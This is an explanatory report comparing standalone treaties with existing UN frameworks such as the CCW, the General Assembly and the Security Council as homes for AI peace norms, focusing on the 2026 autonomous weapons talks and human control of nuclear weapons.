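# International AI Peace Norms: Standalone Agreements or Existing UN Frameworks

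## Peace norms for AI and how the United Nations makes rules

An AI peace norm is a shared rule or expectation that people develop and use artificial intelligence peacefully and safely. Some norms would be legally binding, as treaties are, while others are non-binding commitments that governments state in a resolution or declaration. Governments, UN officials and researchers have proposed both kinds, and they disagree about where to put them. A norm could go into a new treaty, an addition to an old one, resolutions of the UN General Assembly or a decision of the UN Security Council. These routes differ in their voting rules, members and legal effect, so the same norm could bind every country or none, depending on the route.

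The proposals also differ in subject. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres made several requests in one speech to the Security Council on 24 November 2026. He asked for negotiations on a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, for nuclear decisions to rest with human beings alone, and for common baselines for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The first two requests concern military uses of AI, while the third concerns the models that companies build.

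### Three kinds of norm

Governments have argued longest about limits on military use, especially about autonomous weapons systems, which select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes growing support for a two-tier rule. It would prohibit systems that nobody can use in compliance with international humanitarian law, the law on conduct in war, and restrict the rest. States also disagree about how to define these weapons. India, Japan and Singapore want the definition to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage a target, because they fear looser wording would include guided missiles. Most other states think "select" already includes "identify". The talks take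 place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. Their latest round ended on 21 November 2026 with the question of binding rules still open, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

AI in nuclear command is the other main military case. Nuclear command, control and communications systems carry attack warnings to leaders and launch orders to forces. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball argued that AI appeals to commanders because it processes information faster, but that this speed may endanger human oversight of key decisions and the plans behind them. In resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight over these systems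 as a whole.

That is much wider than what the nuclear powers have affirmed for themselves. The resolution takes note of a November 2024 joint statement by China and the United States that they would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". A promise about the final decision still allows the use of AI in every earlier stage, such as early warning and intelligence. In ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), Robin Geiss, head of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, said that AI is entering so many of those stages that it is hard to say at which point humans lose control.

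A duty to use a technology only peacefully is broader than any list of forbidden weapons, since it applies to every use. The standard example is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which reserves the Moon for peaceful purposes. No treaty imposes such a duty on the use of AI. The closest equivalent is a set of General Assembly resolutions on peaceful uses of AI. *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), contrasts these resolutions with the Assembly's work on military AI, which began only in 2024.

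Safety rules for frontier AI apply earlier still, while a developer is building the model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would cap the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model and check compliance by tracking AI chips. Even a company with entirely civilian aims would break this rule if it trained too large a model. The coalition would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, but allow today's safe applications. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that better data and algorithms would still improve models under a fixed cap.

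In practice the three kinds overlap. A software company can use a model that finds software flaws to repair its own code, and a military cyber unit can use the same model to find flaws in an adversary's code and keep them for an attack. The two uses differ in who holds the list of flaws and what they do with it.

All three kinds of norm could apply to this model. Military norms are relevant because, as Bruun and colleagues report, governments listed cyber defence among the opportunities of military AI when Guterres asked for their views. Safety norms are relevant because the European Union's voluntary code of practice directs developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess them for cyber offence. Under a duty of peaceful use, somebody would have to decide whether an army is acting peacefully when it scans its own networks for security flaws.

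No single UN forum covers both the civilian and military uses of such a model. Bruun and colleagues describe a clear separation between military and civilian AI within the UN. Its new scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance have mandates for non-military uses only. Military AI is discussed separately, and *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes three days of informal exchange in Geneva in June 2026 as the first UN gathering on the subject. Guterres told the Security Council that the line between civilian and military technology is blurring. A norm that covers only civilian or only military uses will miss part of what the model can do.

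### What "peaceful" has meant in earlier treaties

The word "peaceful" is harder to use in an AI peace norm than it sounds, as its history in the Outer Space Treaty shows. The first paragraph of the treaty's Article IV bars states from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit, installing them on celestial bodies or stationing them in space. The second paragraph reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies "exclusively for peaceful purposes" and forbids military bases there. SSI's *SPS International Agreements* notes that the second paragraph leaves out "outer space" itself and allows military personnel to take part in scientific research. According to War on the Rocks, international law contains no general requirement to use outer space solely for peaceful purposes.

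The treaty also never defines "peaceful", and lawyers have read it in two ways. One reading is "non-military", which bans all military use of the place or the technology. The other is "non-aggressive", which allows any military use that the UN Charter's rules on force already permit, including self-defence. The United States has long held the second view. China and India hold it too, and Russia does so by implication. But the Charter already prohibits aggression, so a promise to be non-aggressive in space adds very little to it. IISL's *Peaceful Purposes* describes scholars who conclude that the phrase must mean something stronger in space law, given how specifically the space treaties use it.

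The two readings of "peaceful" differ greatly when applied to AI. Under the non-military reading, an army could not use AI even to protect its own networks, whereas under the non-aggressive reading it could use AI to choose targets in a war of self-defence. A draft that says only "peaceful" may attract more signatures because it leaves the meaning open, but the signatories will not have agreed on much.

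As *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 rests on a bargain. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and in return the nuclear-weapon states promise to pursue disarmament and to share peaceful nuclear technology. Access to the technology depends on compliance with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Nearly every state has joined the treaty, which has 191 parties according to If Anyone Builds It, a website with a draft treaty on superintelligence.

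Intentions matter much less under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty than in space law. A state that has joined without nuclear weapons may not build a bomb even for self-defence, so it cannot justify one by reading "peaceful" as "non-aggressive". The treaty can be this strict because it forbids a particular object, leaves the rest of the technology open, and is backed by inspections. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains that the treaty sets the commitments and the IAEA independently verifies them. The arrangement is unequal, since the nuclear-weapon states keep their arsenals in the meantime.

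Many AI proposals borrow from this approach. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) collects the common objections, including that private actors play a prominent role in AI and that governments share no view of its dangers comparable to the reaction to Hiroshima in 1945. Inspection may be a further difficulty, because the defensive and offensive versions of the flaw-finding model may be the same file, whereas inspectors can tell a reactor from a warhead.

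### How a treaty comes to bind a state

A treaty binds a state because the state has agreed to it, which happens in stages. Governments first negotiate a text and adopt it, which fixes the wording but does not yet oblige anyone to follow the rules. A government then signs the treaty to show support and, normally, an intention to ratify it. By ratifying, the state formally consents to be bound, usually after its parliament has approved. The treaty enters into force once it meets the condition set in its text, most often a minimum number of ratifications.

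The Outer Space Treaty went through these steps quickly. The General Assembly commended the text in December 1966, and governments began signing in Washington, London and Moscow on 27 January 1967. The US Senate gave its consent on 25 April, and the treaty entered into force on 10 October.

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties 1969* (1969) classifies states by their relationship to a treaty. A "negotiating State" helped to draw up and adopt the text. A "contracting State" has consented to be bound, whether or not the treaty is in force. A "party" has consented to be bound, and the treaty is in force for it. A state that is not a party is a "third State". Articles 34 to 38 cover third states, and the general rule is that a treaty creates no obligations for them without their consent.

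On 4 December 2026, the parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons ended their first review conference by calling on all nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control, and they named AI among the risks. According to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), 75 countries have ratified the treaty. Another 26 that have only signed it attended, and 46 more came as observers. All nine countries that have or probably have nuclear weapons boycotted the meeting, and the treaty does not bind any of them.

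A treaty rule can also bind states outside the treaty if it becomes customary international law. This happens when states generally follow the rule and do so because they believe the law requires it. States may already practise human control of nuclear weapons, which China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States have all affirmed, but there is much less evidence that they consider it a legal duty. The General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions, and the United Nations record lists France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States among the nine. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the text or abstained. These governments seem willing to announce human control as their own policy but unwilling to accept it as a legal obligation to other states. This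 reluctance may be one reason why, in July 2026, a group of Nobel laureates and other experts called for a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI in nuclear operations, a call that Clarke (2026) reported in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*.

Consent also governs how countries amend and leave treaties. The Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* explains that an amendment to that treaty binds only the countries that approve it, and that a country can leave a year after giving notice. Leaving is harder when a treaty has no exit clause. Under the Vienna Convention's rules, which Finke quotes, a party may then withdraw if all the others consent, if the parties meant to allow withdrawal, or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A fundamental change of circumstances can also justify leaving, but only if nobody foresaw it, the old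 circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Finke finds it hard to predict what would meet that test for an agreement to limit AI, but offers one likely scenario in which a country outside the agreement gains a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than those inside it.

### What each UN body can decide

The United Nations Charter of 1945 is itself a treaty, and it gives the organisation's bodies very different powers.

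The General Assembly can discuss almost any subject but has almost no power to give its members orders. Each of the 193 member states has one vote, and none has a veto. Articles 10, 11 and 14 let the Assembly make recommendations, including on disarmament and the regulation of armaments, and Article 13 requires it to start studies and encourage the development of international law. Under Article 18, a recommendation on peace and security needs two-thirds of the members present and voting. If a question calls for action, Article 11 requires the Assembly to refer it to the Security Council. Resolution 80/23 "demands" human control of nuclear command systems, but that word has no more legal force than a request. The Assembly does have power over the UN's own organization. It approves the budget under Article 17 and can set up new bodies under Article 22. It created the scientific panel on AI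 and the Global Dialogue by resolution in August 2025, without a vote.

The Security Council can bind every UN member, including those not on it, because members agree under Article 25 of the UN Charter to carry out its decisions. Five of its fifteen seats belong permanently to China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Article 27 requires nine votes for any decision and, on all but procedural matters, the agreement of the five permanent members, which gives each of them a veto. Article 24 gives the Council primary responsibility for peace and security. If it finds a threat to the peace under Article 39, it can order measures such as sanctions under Article 41 or authorise force under Article 42. Article 26 also makes it responsible for drawing up plans for a system to regulate armaments, though it can only submit those plans to the members. The Council has mostly discussed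 AI without acting on it. Its high-level debate in September 2025, for instance, was not meant to produce a decision.

A specialised agency, such as the International Telecommunication Union, is an organisation that governments founded by a separate agreement and that has a formal link to the UN under Articles 57 and 63. Its founding agreement determines what it can decide, and its rules apply only to its members. Article 59 requires the UN to start negotiations for new agencies where appropriate, so a world AI agency could begin this way, but the states concerned would still have to agree on its powers. Article 59 also refers to the aims in Article 55, which are economic, social, cultural and humanitarian. An agency for AI safety or for sharing AI's benefits fits these aims far more easily than one that polices weapons. The IAEA, the usual model for an AI agency, is not formally a specialised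 agency. It has its own statute and reports to both the General Assembly and the Security Council.

A treaty conference is a meeting where governments negotiate and adopt the text of a treaty. Under Article 62, the Economic and Social Council, a UN body of 54 members, can prepare draft conventions and call conferences on economic, social and related matters. The General Assembly can convene conferences on other subjects, and governments can also meet outside the UN, as they did for the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. Participants can choose their own voting rule, and if they don't, the Vienna Convention's default is a two-thirds majority. The CCW talks use consensus, so one objection can block a text. Adoption only settles the wording, and each state then decides whether to ratify the treaty. EPIL's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties 1969*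 recounts, for example, that a UN commission of legal experts finished drafting that convention in 1966, and that a conference worked on it in 1968 and 1969 and adopted it on 22 May 1969. It took until 1980 for enough states to ratify it.

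## What separates a standalone agreement from an existing framework

Governments can negotiate a new treaty at a UN conference, and they can also attach new rules to an old treaty that no UN body controls. Choosing between a standalone agreement and an existing framework therefore involves four separate questions: whether the text is new or attached to an older one, whether the forum is the UN, whether decisions need consensus or only a majority, and whether the result is binding.

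### The four questions

A standalone agreement has its own members, definitions and conditions for entering into force. A text attached to an existing treaty, such as a protocol, takes much of this from the parent treaty, along with the parent's limits. For example, Article 1 of the CCW, as published in the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005), applies the convention and its protocols to armed conflict. Article 8 requires a new protocol to concern a category of conventional weapons that the existing protocols don't cover. A rule on autonomous weapons would fit within these limits, but a cap on the training of civilian frontier models or a rule on AI in nuclear command would not.

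Talks are UN talks when a UN body calls them and sets their mandate, and every member state can then normally attend. Governments that meet outside the UN set their own terms for taking part, as the sponsors of the landmine and cluster munition treaties did. A meeting's location is a poor guide to whether it is a UN process. The CCW's parties meet at the UN's offices in Geneva, and the Secretary-General, as the treaty's depositary, keeps its records and notifies its members, but the parties make the decisions.

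Under a consensus rule, a text passes if no government objects, so a government that dislikes it can still let it through by staying silent. This in effect gives every participating government a veto. A majority rule, often two-thirds for a treaty, allows a text to pass over objections. The Security Council combines the two by taking votes but giving five members a veto.

The texts that governments agree on are political commitments unless they are ratified treaties or binding Security Council decisions, and a document's name may not show which kind it is. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that on 21 November 2026 the CCW's 128 parties agreed to spend two years on "the elaboration of an international instrument", after some of them had objected to the word "negotiate". An instrument could be a treaty or a list of principles, so the parties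 have not yet decided whether the result will be legally binding.

Drafters settle these questions in different places, so they can combine the answers almost freely. The mandate for the talks names the forum, the rules of procedure fix how participants decide, and the text determines whether it stands alone and whether it binds. For example, UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* describes how a group of government experts, working under a binding treaty, adopted eleven principles on autonomous weapons in 2018 and 2019 to guide its later work. Those principles created no legal duties, even though the treaty is binding. The main constraint is that drafters who add to an older treaty must accept its procedures as well as its scope.

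### Four cases that blur the line

A CCW protocol on autonomous weapons would add new law to an existing convention. The convention is a treaty, not a UN organ, but it originated in the UN. According to its official UN status record, *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*, a conference called by the General Assembly adopted the text in Geneva in October 1980. Existing parties can decline any new protocol. The United States joined the convention in March 1995 but did not accept its protocol on incendiary weapons until January 2009, and France joined in 1988 but did not accept that protocol until 2002. Although the convention has 128 parties, a new protocol would have no members until governments individually accepted it.

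The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a standalone treaty, but the UN General Assembly commissioned it. In resolution 71/258, *Taking forward multilateral nuclear disarmament negotiations* (2017), the Assembly decided to convene a conference in New York to negotiate "a legally binding instrument to prohibit nuclear weapons". The conference would follow the Assembly's rules of procedure unless it agreed otherwise, so participants could decide by vote and no single state could block them. The Assembly could not ban the weapons itself, and it could only encourage its members to attend.

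Reif (2016) reported in *UN Approves Start of Nuclear Ban Talks* that the Assembly's disarmament committee backed the plan by 123 votes to 38, with 16 abstentions, despite pressure from the major nuclear-armed powers. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 23 December 2016. The conference adopted the treaty on 7 July 2017 (United Nations, *UN Conference on Treaty to Prohibit Nuclear Weapons*), after little more than four weeks of scheduled meetings.

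A UN conference negotiated the Arms Trade Treaty under a consensus rule, but the General Assembly adopted it by vote. The treaty requires states that export weapons to assess whether buyers could use them for serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. On 28 March 2013, the conference's president, Peter Woolcott of Australia, ruled that there was no consensus because Iran, North Korea and Syria objected. Costa Rica then introduced a resolution in the General Assembly with the treaty attached. Approval required a two-thirds majority, according to DW's *UN Arms Trade Treaty* (2013). On 2 April, the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions, as the United Nations' *Overwhelming Majority of States in General Assembly Say ‘Yes’* (2013) records. The same three states voted against it. The treaty was still a new, binding text from the UN despite the change in decision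 rule.

Several governments disliked the method. Egypt abstained and called the vote "a dangerous precedent" for disarmament agreements. China also abstained, partly because it opposed pushing a text through the Assembly without consensus. Pakistan voted in favour, but its delegate insisted that the vote set no precedent and that consensus at the UN still meant adoption "without formal objection or vote".

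Supporters of a blocked protocol on autonomous weapons could take it to the UN General Assembly to avoid the need for consensus in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). But under Article 8 of the CCW, only a conference called under the convention can add a protocol to it. The Assembly would have to adopt the text as a new treaty, which would make it a standalone agreement rather than an addition to an existing framework.

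The International Atomic Energy Agency is independent of the UN but reports to it. In a 1957 agreement, reprinted in the IAEA's *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the United Nations* (1959), the UN recognised the agency as "an autonomous international organization". The agency must tell both the General Assembly and the Security Council about any case of non-compliance. It must also "consider" UN resolutions that concern it, a much weaker duty than obeying them. The agency already existed when its members and the Assembly approved this arrangement in October and November 1957. Governments could likewise found an AI agency outside the UN and connect it to the UN afterwards.

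### Six options for an AI norm

Only six of the many possible combinations of answers to the four questions are realistic. Governments that want a non-binding norm can put it in a General Assembly resolution or in a political declaration of their own. If they want a norm that binds states without each one's specific consent, they need a Security Council decision. Any other binding norm requires a treaty, which can be a protocol to an existing convention, a standalone treaty negotiated in the UN or a standalone treaty negotiated outside it.

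| Option | Text | Forum | Decision rule | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Attached to a convention | The convention's parties | Set by the convention and its practice; consensus in the CCW | States that accept the protocol |
| General Assembly norm | New resolution | UN | Majority vote, or adoption without a vote | Nobody |
| Security Council decision | New resolution | UN | Nine of fifteen votes and no veto | All UN members |
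| Standalone treaty in the UN | New treaty | UN conference or General Assembly | Consensus or majority | States that ratify |
| Standalone treaty outside the UN | New treaty | Governments that choose to take part | Whatever they choose | States that ratify |
| Political declaration | New declaration | Usually outside the UN | Each government decides whether to endorse it | Nobody |

The same option can work under different voting rules, so a different rule does not create a separate option. The Arms Trade Treaty and the nuclear ban were both standalone treaties negotiated in the UN, but the Arms Trade Treaty conference needed consensus, while the nuclear ban conference could vote.

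Governments can also use several options for the same problem. ATT Monitor's *The 2026 Report* (2026) looks for ways that the Arms Trade Treaty and a political declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas support each other. The treaty regulates who may receive weapons, and the declaration concerns how armed forces use them around civilians. Governments could adopt a similar mix for AI, such as a treaty on autonomous weapons and a declaration on nuclear command.

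### Feasibility, enforcement and participation

Feasibility is about whether governments can adopt a norm and which governments have to agree. The number of states in favour can matter less than which states can block it. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a tally by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, reported that 98 states wanted binding rules halfway through the CCW conference in November 2026. The conference still did not order treaty negotiations, which Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed to opposition from the United States and Russia. Once adopted, a treaty also needs enough states to join before it enters into force. A CCW protocol needs twenty states to accept it, and the Arms Trade Treaty needed fifty ratifications.

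Enforcement is the response to a finding of breach, from publicity to sanctions or force. It depends on verification, the means by which parties check on one another, and a binding text may provide for neither. When China signed the CCW in 1981, it complained that the convention "fails to provide for supervision or verification of any violation". West Germany had proposed a committee of experts to examine alleged violations, but the negotiators could not agree on it. Pakistan's delegate similarly complained that the Arms Trade Treaty lacked a clear way to hold exporters to account. The last column of the table therefore shows who has a legal duty, but gives little indication of what would happen to a state that ignored it.

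Participation here means participation by the states whose conduct the norm is supposed to change. The CCW's preamble calls for all states to join, "especially the militarily significant States". The list of these states depends on the norm. For limits on frontier AI, it is short and starts with the United States and China, where the leading developers are. For autonomous weapons, it is probably much longer, because an armed drone costs far less to build than a frontier model.

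A treaty with few members can do well on this criterion. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, had only two members. When it expired in February 2026, no binding limits on strategic arsenals remained for the first time since 1972, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026).

### Why adoption and participation can pull apart

Under majority voting, no single state can block a treaty, but any state can refuse to join it. The nuclear ban is the clearest example. Negotiators adopted a text less than seven months after the Assembly's mandate, and the treaty's parties and signatories now make up a majority of the world's countries, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that NATO countries, South Korea, Australia and Japan, which rely on American nuclear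 protection, were also absent from the treaty's first review conference. Before the negotiations began, Reif's *Controversial Nuclear Ban Talks to Begin* (2016) had already described uncertainty over how many states that depend on nuclear deterrence would take part.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has had the opposite problem. Its members include the five nuclear powers it recognises, but its latest review conference was the third in a row to end without a consensus outcome, as allAfrica also reported. Agreement is harder to reach when the key states all take part and each can object.

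At the 2013 vote on the Arms Trade Treaty, China argued that a treaty concluded without consensus would never become universal. The record since then partly supports this. According to The Brussels Times' *EU arms export rules face scrutiny as global conflicts sustain illicit trade* (2026), the treaty had 118 parties by August 2026. That is well short of the 154 states that voted for the text, so some governments that supported it have not joined. However, China abstained but joined in 2020, so an abstention at adoption need not be final.

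Consensus does not guarantee participation either. A government can let a text pass and then not ratify it, or hold out for changes until the text requires little of anyone. The CCW decision of November 2026 kept the United States and Russia in the talks, but in The New Indian Express, campaigners from Stop Killer Robots called the resulting mandate "watered-down".

How much a gap in participation matters depends on the norm's purpose. Supporters of a weapons ban may hope it will put some pressure on states that don't join. Missing states are a much bigger problem for a cap on frontier AI training. If 150 countries ratified one without the United States and China, most of the companies it was meant to restrain would be free to continue.

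## A protocol under an existing convention: the autonomous weapons talks

The longest attempt to put an AI norm into an existing treaty concerns autonomous weapons. Since 2013, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed whether to add a sixth protocol, covering these weapons. By November 2026, most of them wanted to start negotiating it but still could not.

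### How the convention gains a protocol

Any party can propose a protocol at any time. Under Article 8 of the convention, the UN Secretary-General then asks the parties whether to hold a conference on the proposal. If a majority agrees (at least 65 of the 128 parties), he must convene one and invite every state, including those outside the convention.

For autonomous weapons, the parties have instead worked through their regular meetings and review conferences, which decide by consensus. That requirement comes from the parties' own practice, since the convention never uses the word "consensus" and Article 8 provides only that a conference "may agree" on a protocol and adopt it in the same manner as the convention.

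Supporters of a treaty may therefore already have enough support to force a conference. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties that were ready to negotiate in August 2026, and by September Human Rights Watch (2026), which campaigns for a treaty, put the figure at 70. But a government that supports negotiations in a speech might still say no when the Secretary-General asks about a conference that Russia and the United States oppose. The conference might also keep the custom of deciding by consensus, which would move the deadlock from the start of the talks to the end.

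The choice of path also affects which governments can take part. In November 2026, Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference chair over the exclusion of several non-member countries from the negotiations, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Guardian. Egypt, which signed the convention in 1981 but never ratified it, could have participated fully in an Article 8 conference on a new protocol.

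A state must accept at least two protocols when it joins the convention and can add others later. A new protocol enters into force six months after the twentieth state accepts it. According to the United Nations' *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions*, a conference in Vienna adopted the protocol on blinding laser weapons on 13 October 1995, and it entered into force almost three years later, on 30 July 1998. The protocol has 109 parties, so roughly twenty members of the convention have not joined even this narrow ban.

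Article 7 deals with wars in which only some of the states fighting have accepted a protocol. Those that have accepted it must follow it towards each other, but not towards an enemy that has not, unless that enemy declares that it accepts the rules and then applies them. If Ukraine joined a protocol on autonomous weapons and Russia did not, the protocol would not restrain Ukraine's use of them against Russian forces. A state can withdraw on a year's notice, but if it is fighting a war when the year ends, its obligations last until the war is over.

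### Whether the convention has made new law in 30 years

The convention's record matters to anyone choosing a framework for an AI norm. Bot Mutiny repeats The Guardian's statement that the CCW has passed no new laws regulating weapons in the past 30 years. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with Protocol V, which is binding law and 23 years old. The ICRC edition of the treaty includes the amendments and protocols that the parties adopted up to 28 November 2003, the date of Protocol V.

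The Guardian's claim is right in a narrower sense. Protocol V requires the parties to a conflict to reduce the dangers from explosive remnants of war, such as unexploded shells. It mostly concerns clearing up after the fighting and does not ban the use of any particular weapon. The convention's parties last tightened the limits on using a weapon in May 1996, when they revised the protocol on mines. In 2001 they also amended Article 1 to extend the convention from wars between states to civil wars. So they have made new law since 1996, but they have not restricted another type of weapon, which is what a protocol on autonomous weapons would have to do.

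### What a protocol would leave out

Because the convention applies only in armed conflict, a protocol would not cover police use of autonomous weapons or most of what happens before a war. The existing protocols mainly regulate the use of weapons, and none bans research or production. The convention's preamble mentions "production, stockpiling and proliferation" only as subjects that other disarmament talks might settle.

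The convention leaves some room for rules that apply in peacetime. UNODA notes that the blinding laser protocol also prohibits transferring the weapons to any state or non-state entity, and such transfers can happen outside war. Negotiators could write a similar ban for autonomous weapons. But a protocol like the existing ones would still let a company train a targeting model and let a government test it, install it in thousands of drones and store them. The convention would have even less reach over the general-purpose AI from which engineers might build the targeting software.

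### From informal meetings to a draft text

Diplomats and specialists first met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, under a mandate the parties agreed in 2013, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The Fifth Review Conference then created a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016. Despite its name, the group is made up of government delegations, and it also works by consensus. After a week of talks in 2018, it adopted a report with more than 20 non-binding principles and recommendations. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots complained in *Majority call for a new ban treaty to retain human control* (2018) that a small number of states had prevented anything stronger.

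The same thing happened in 2021. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, reported that a small group including India, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States had used the consensus rule to block progress. The experts could not recommend a mandate for their future work. They left the question to the Sixth Review Conference, which agreed only to continue discussions, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021). Human Rights Watch (2022) judged that the CCW was unlikely to produce a binding text, blaming the consensus rule, the lack of deadlines and the lack of a common purpose.

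In November 2023 the parties gave the group a more specific mandate, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). Elements are parts, such as a definition or a prohibition, from which negotiators could assemble a full text. The words "without prejudging its nature" left open whether that text would be a treaty, so governments that opposed a treaty could help draft the text without agreeing to one. It was also the group's first three-year mandate, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*.

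The group's Dutch chair revised a draft, known as the rolling text, from session to session. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. India, Japan and Singapore had wanted this narrower wording. The draft came with the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a government could accept a paragraph and still reject the whole.

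In September 2025, states disagreed over whether to keep "lethal" in the name of the weapons. China, India, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States were among those that insisted on keeping it because the mandate used it. Brazil, Ireland, Norway, Switzerland and others wanted to drop it. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, they argued that humanitarian law does not distinguish weapons by lethality and that autonomous weapons can also damage objects. If a protocol covered only lethal systems, states might dispute whether it applied to a machine designed to destroy radars or vehicles.

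According to a UN transcript, the chair told the conference's preparatory committee that the experts had adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised* called it the first global accord on autonomous weapons, an overstatement because the report has no legal force. The report defines the weapons and affirms the need for human control over them. Campaigners objected that it omitted weapons designed to strike people, and said that the United States, Russia and their allies had weakened the text in the final week of talks.

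### Whether existing law is enough

The main argument against a protocol is that the law already covers autonomous weapons. International humanitarian law applies to every weapon, old or new. Commanders must distinguish fighters from civilians, and they may not attack if they expect civilian harm excessive compared with the military gain. A weapon that cannot meet these standards is unlawful to use, whether a person or a computer selects the target.

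Russia took this position at the 2026 conference. Jurist reports that it also cited a paper it submitted in 2024, in which it argued that the experts had to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms. It largely favours letting each state impose its own controls in line with humanitarian law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), another summary of The Guardian's reporting. The United Kingdom has likewise argued that existing law is a sufficient basis for regulation.

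Most governments at the conference replied that nobody had designed the laws of war for automated targeting. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) explains that this is a problem because the user of such a weapon probably won't know who or what it will strike, or when and where. Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a district for six hours and attack anything that resembles an armoured vehicle. She has to weigh the likely harm to civilians, but she cannot tell who will be standing near a vehicle that the drone has not yet found.

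Launching this drone may then already be illegal, as defenders of existing law can argue, but the general rules set no limit on how long a drone may search or how large an area it may cover, so each army has to decide for itself. A protocol could set such limits. These restrictions, the second half of the two-tier approach, would add the most to existing law. The first half adds less because it prohibits systems that nobody can use lawfully anyway. A ban on systems that target people, which Human Rights Watch also wants, would clearly be new.

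The adequacy of existing law is also a weaker reason to refuse a treaty than it may seem. The convention's preamble calls for both the "codification" of the law of armed conflict, which means writing down existing rules, and its "progressive development", which means adding new ones. The preamble also recalls the old principle against weapons that cause superfluous injury, yet the parties adopted a specific ban on blinding lasers. A government that thinks the law is sufficient could accept a protocol that restated it and give up little.

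Such a government may refuse because it expects the negotiations to go beyond a restatement, or because it dislikes having the obligations in a form that other states can quote against it, which is what supporters of a treaty want. Human Rights Watch (2023) argued that a treaty would give states clear obligations for which others could hold them to account, and could also influence states outside it by stigmatising the weapons. Voluntary measures would do this less well.

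### What the numbers of supporters measure

Several counts of supporters circulated in 2026, and they measured different things. In September 2025, Brazil read out a statement for 42 states that considered the experts' draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. By September 2026, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, 70 of them parties to the convention. Halfway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots put the figure at 98. According to Jurist, that count includes some states that were only open to negotiating a binding text, so it does not show that 22 more governments began demanding a treaty within two months.

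The figures are higher still in the General Assembly, where any UN member can vote, whether or not it belongs to the CCW. Its disarmament committee has voted each autumn on a resolution about autonomous weapons. In November 2024 the committee approved the text by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions. In 2025, Stop Killer Robots counted 156 votes in favour, 5 against and 8 abstentions. The United States, which had not opposed the 2024 resolution, voted against the 2025 one, as did Russia.

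In October 2026 the number in favour rose to 163, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Commentators sometimes quote 166, as Electe's *The Treaty That Explains Everything* (2026) does. That number matches the full Assembly's vote in December 2024 (166 to 3, with 15 abstentions), so it is not comparable with the committee votes.

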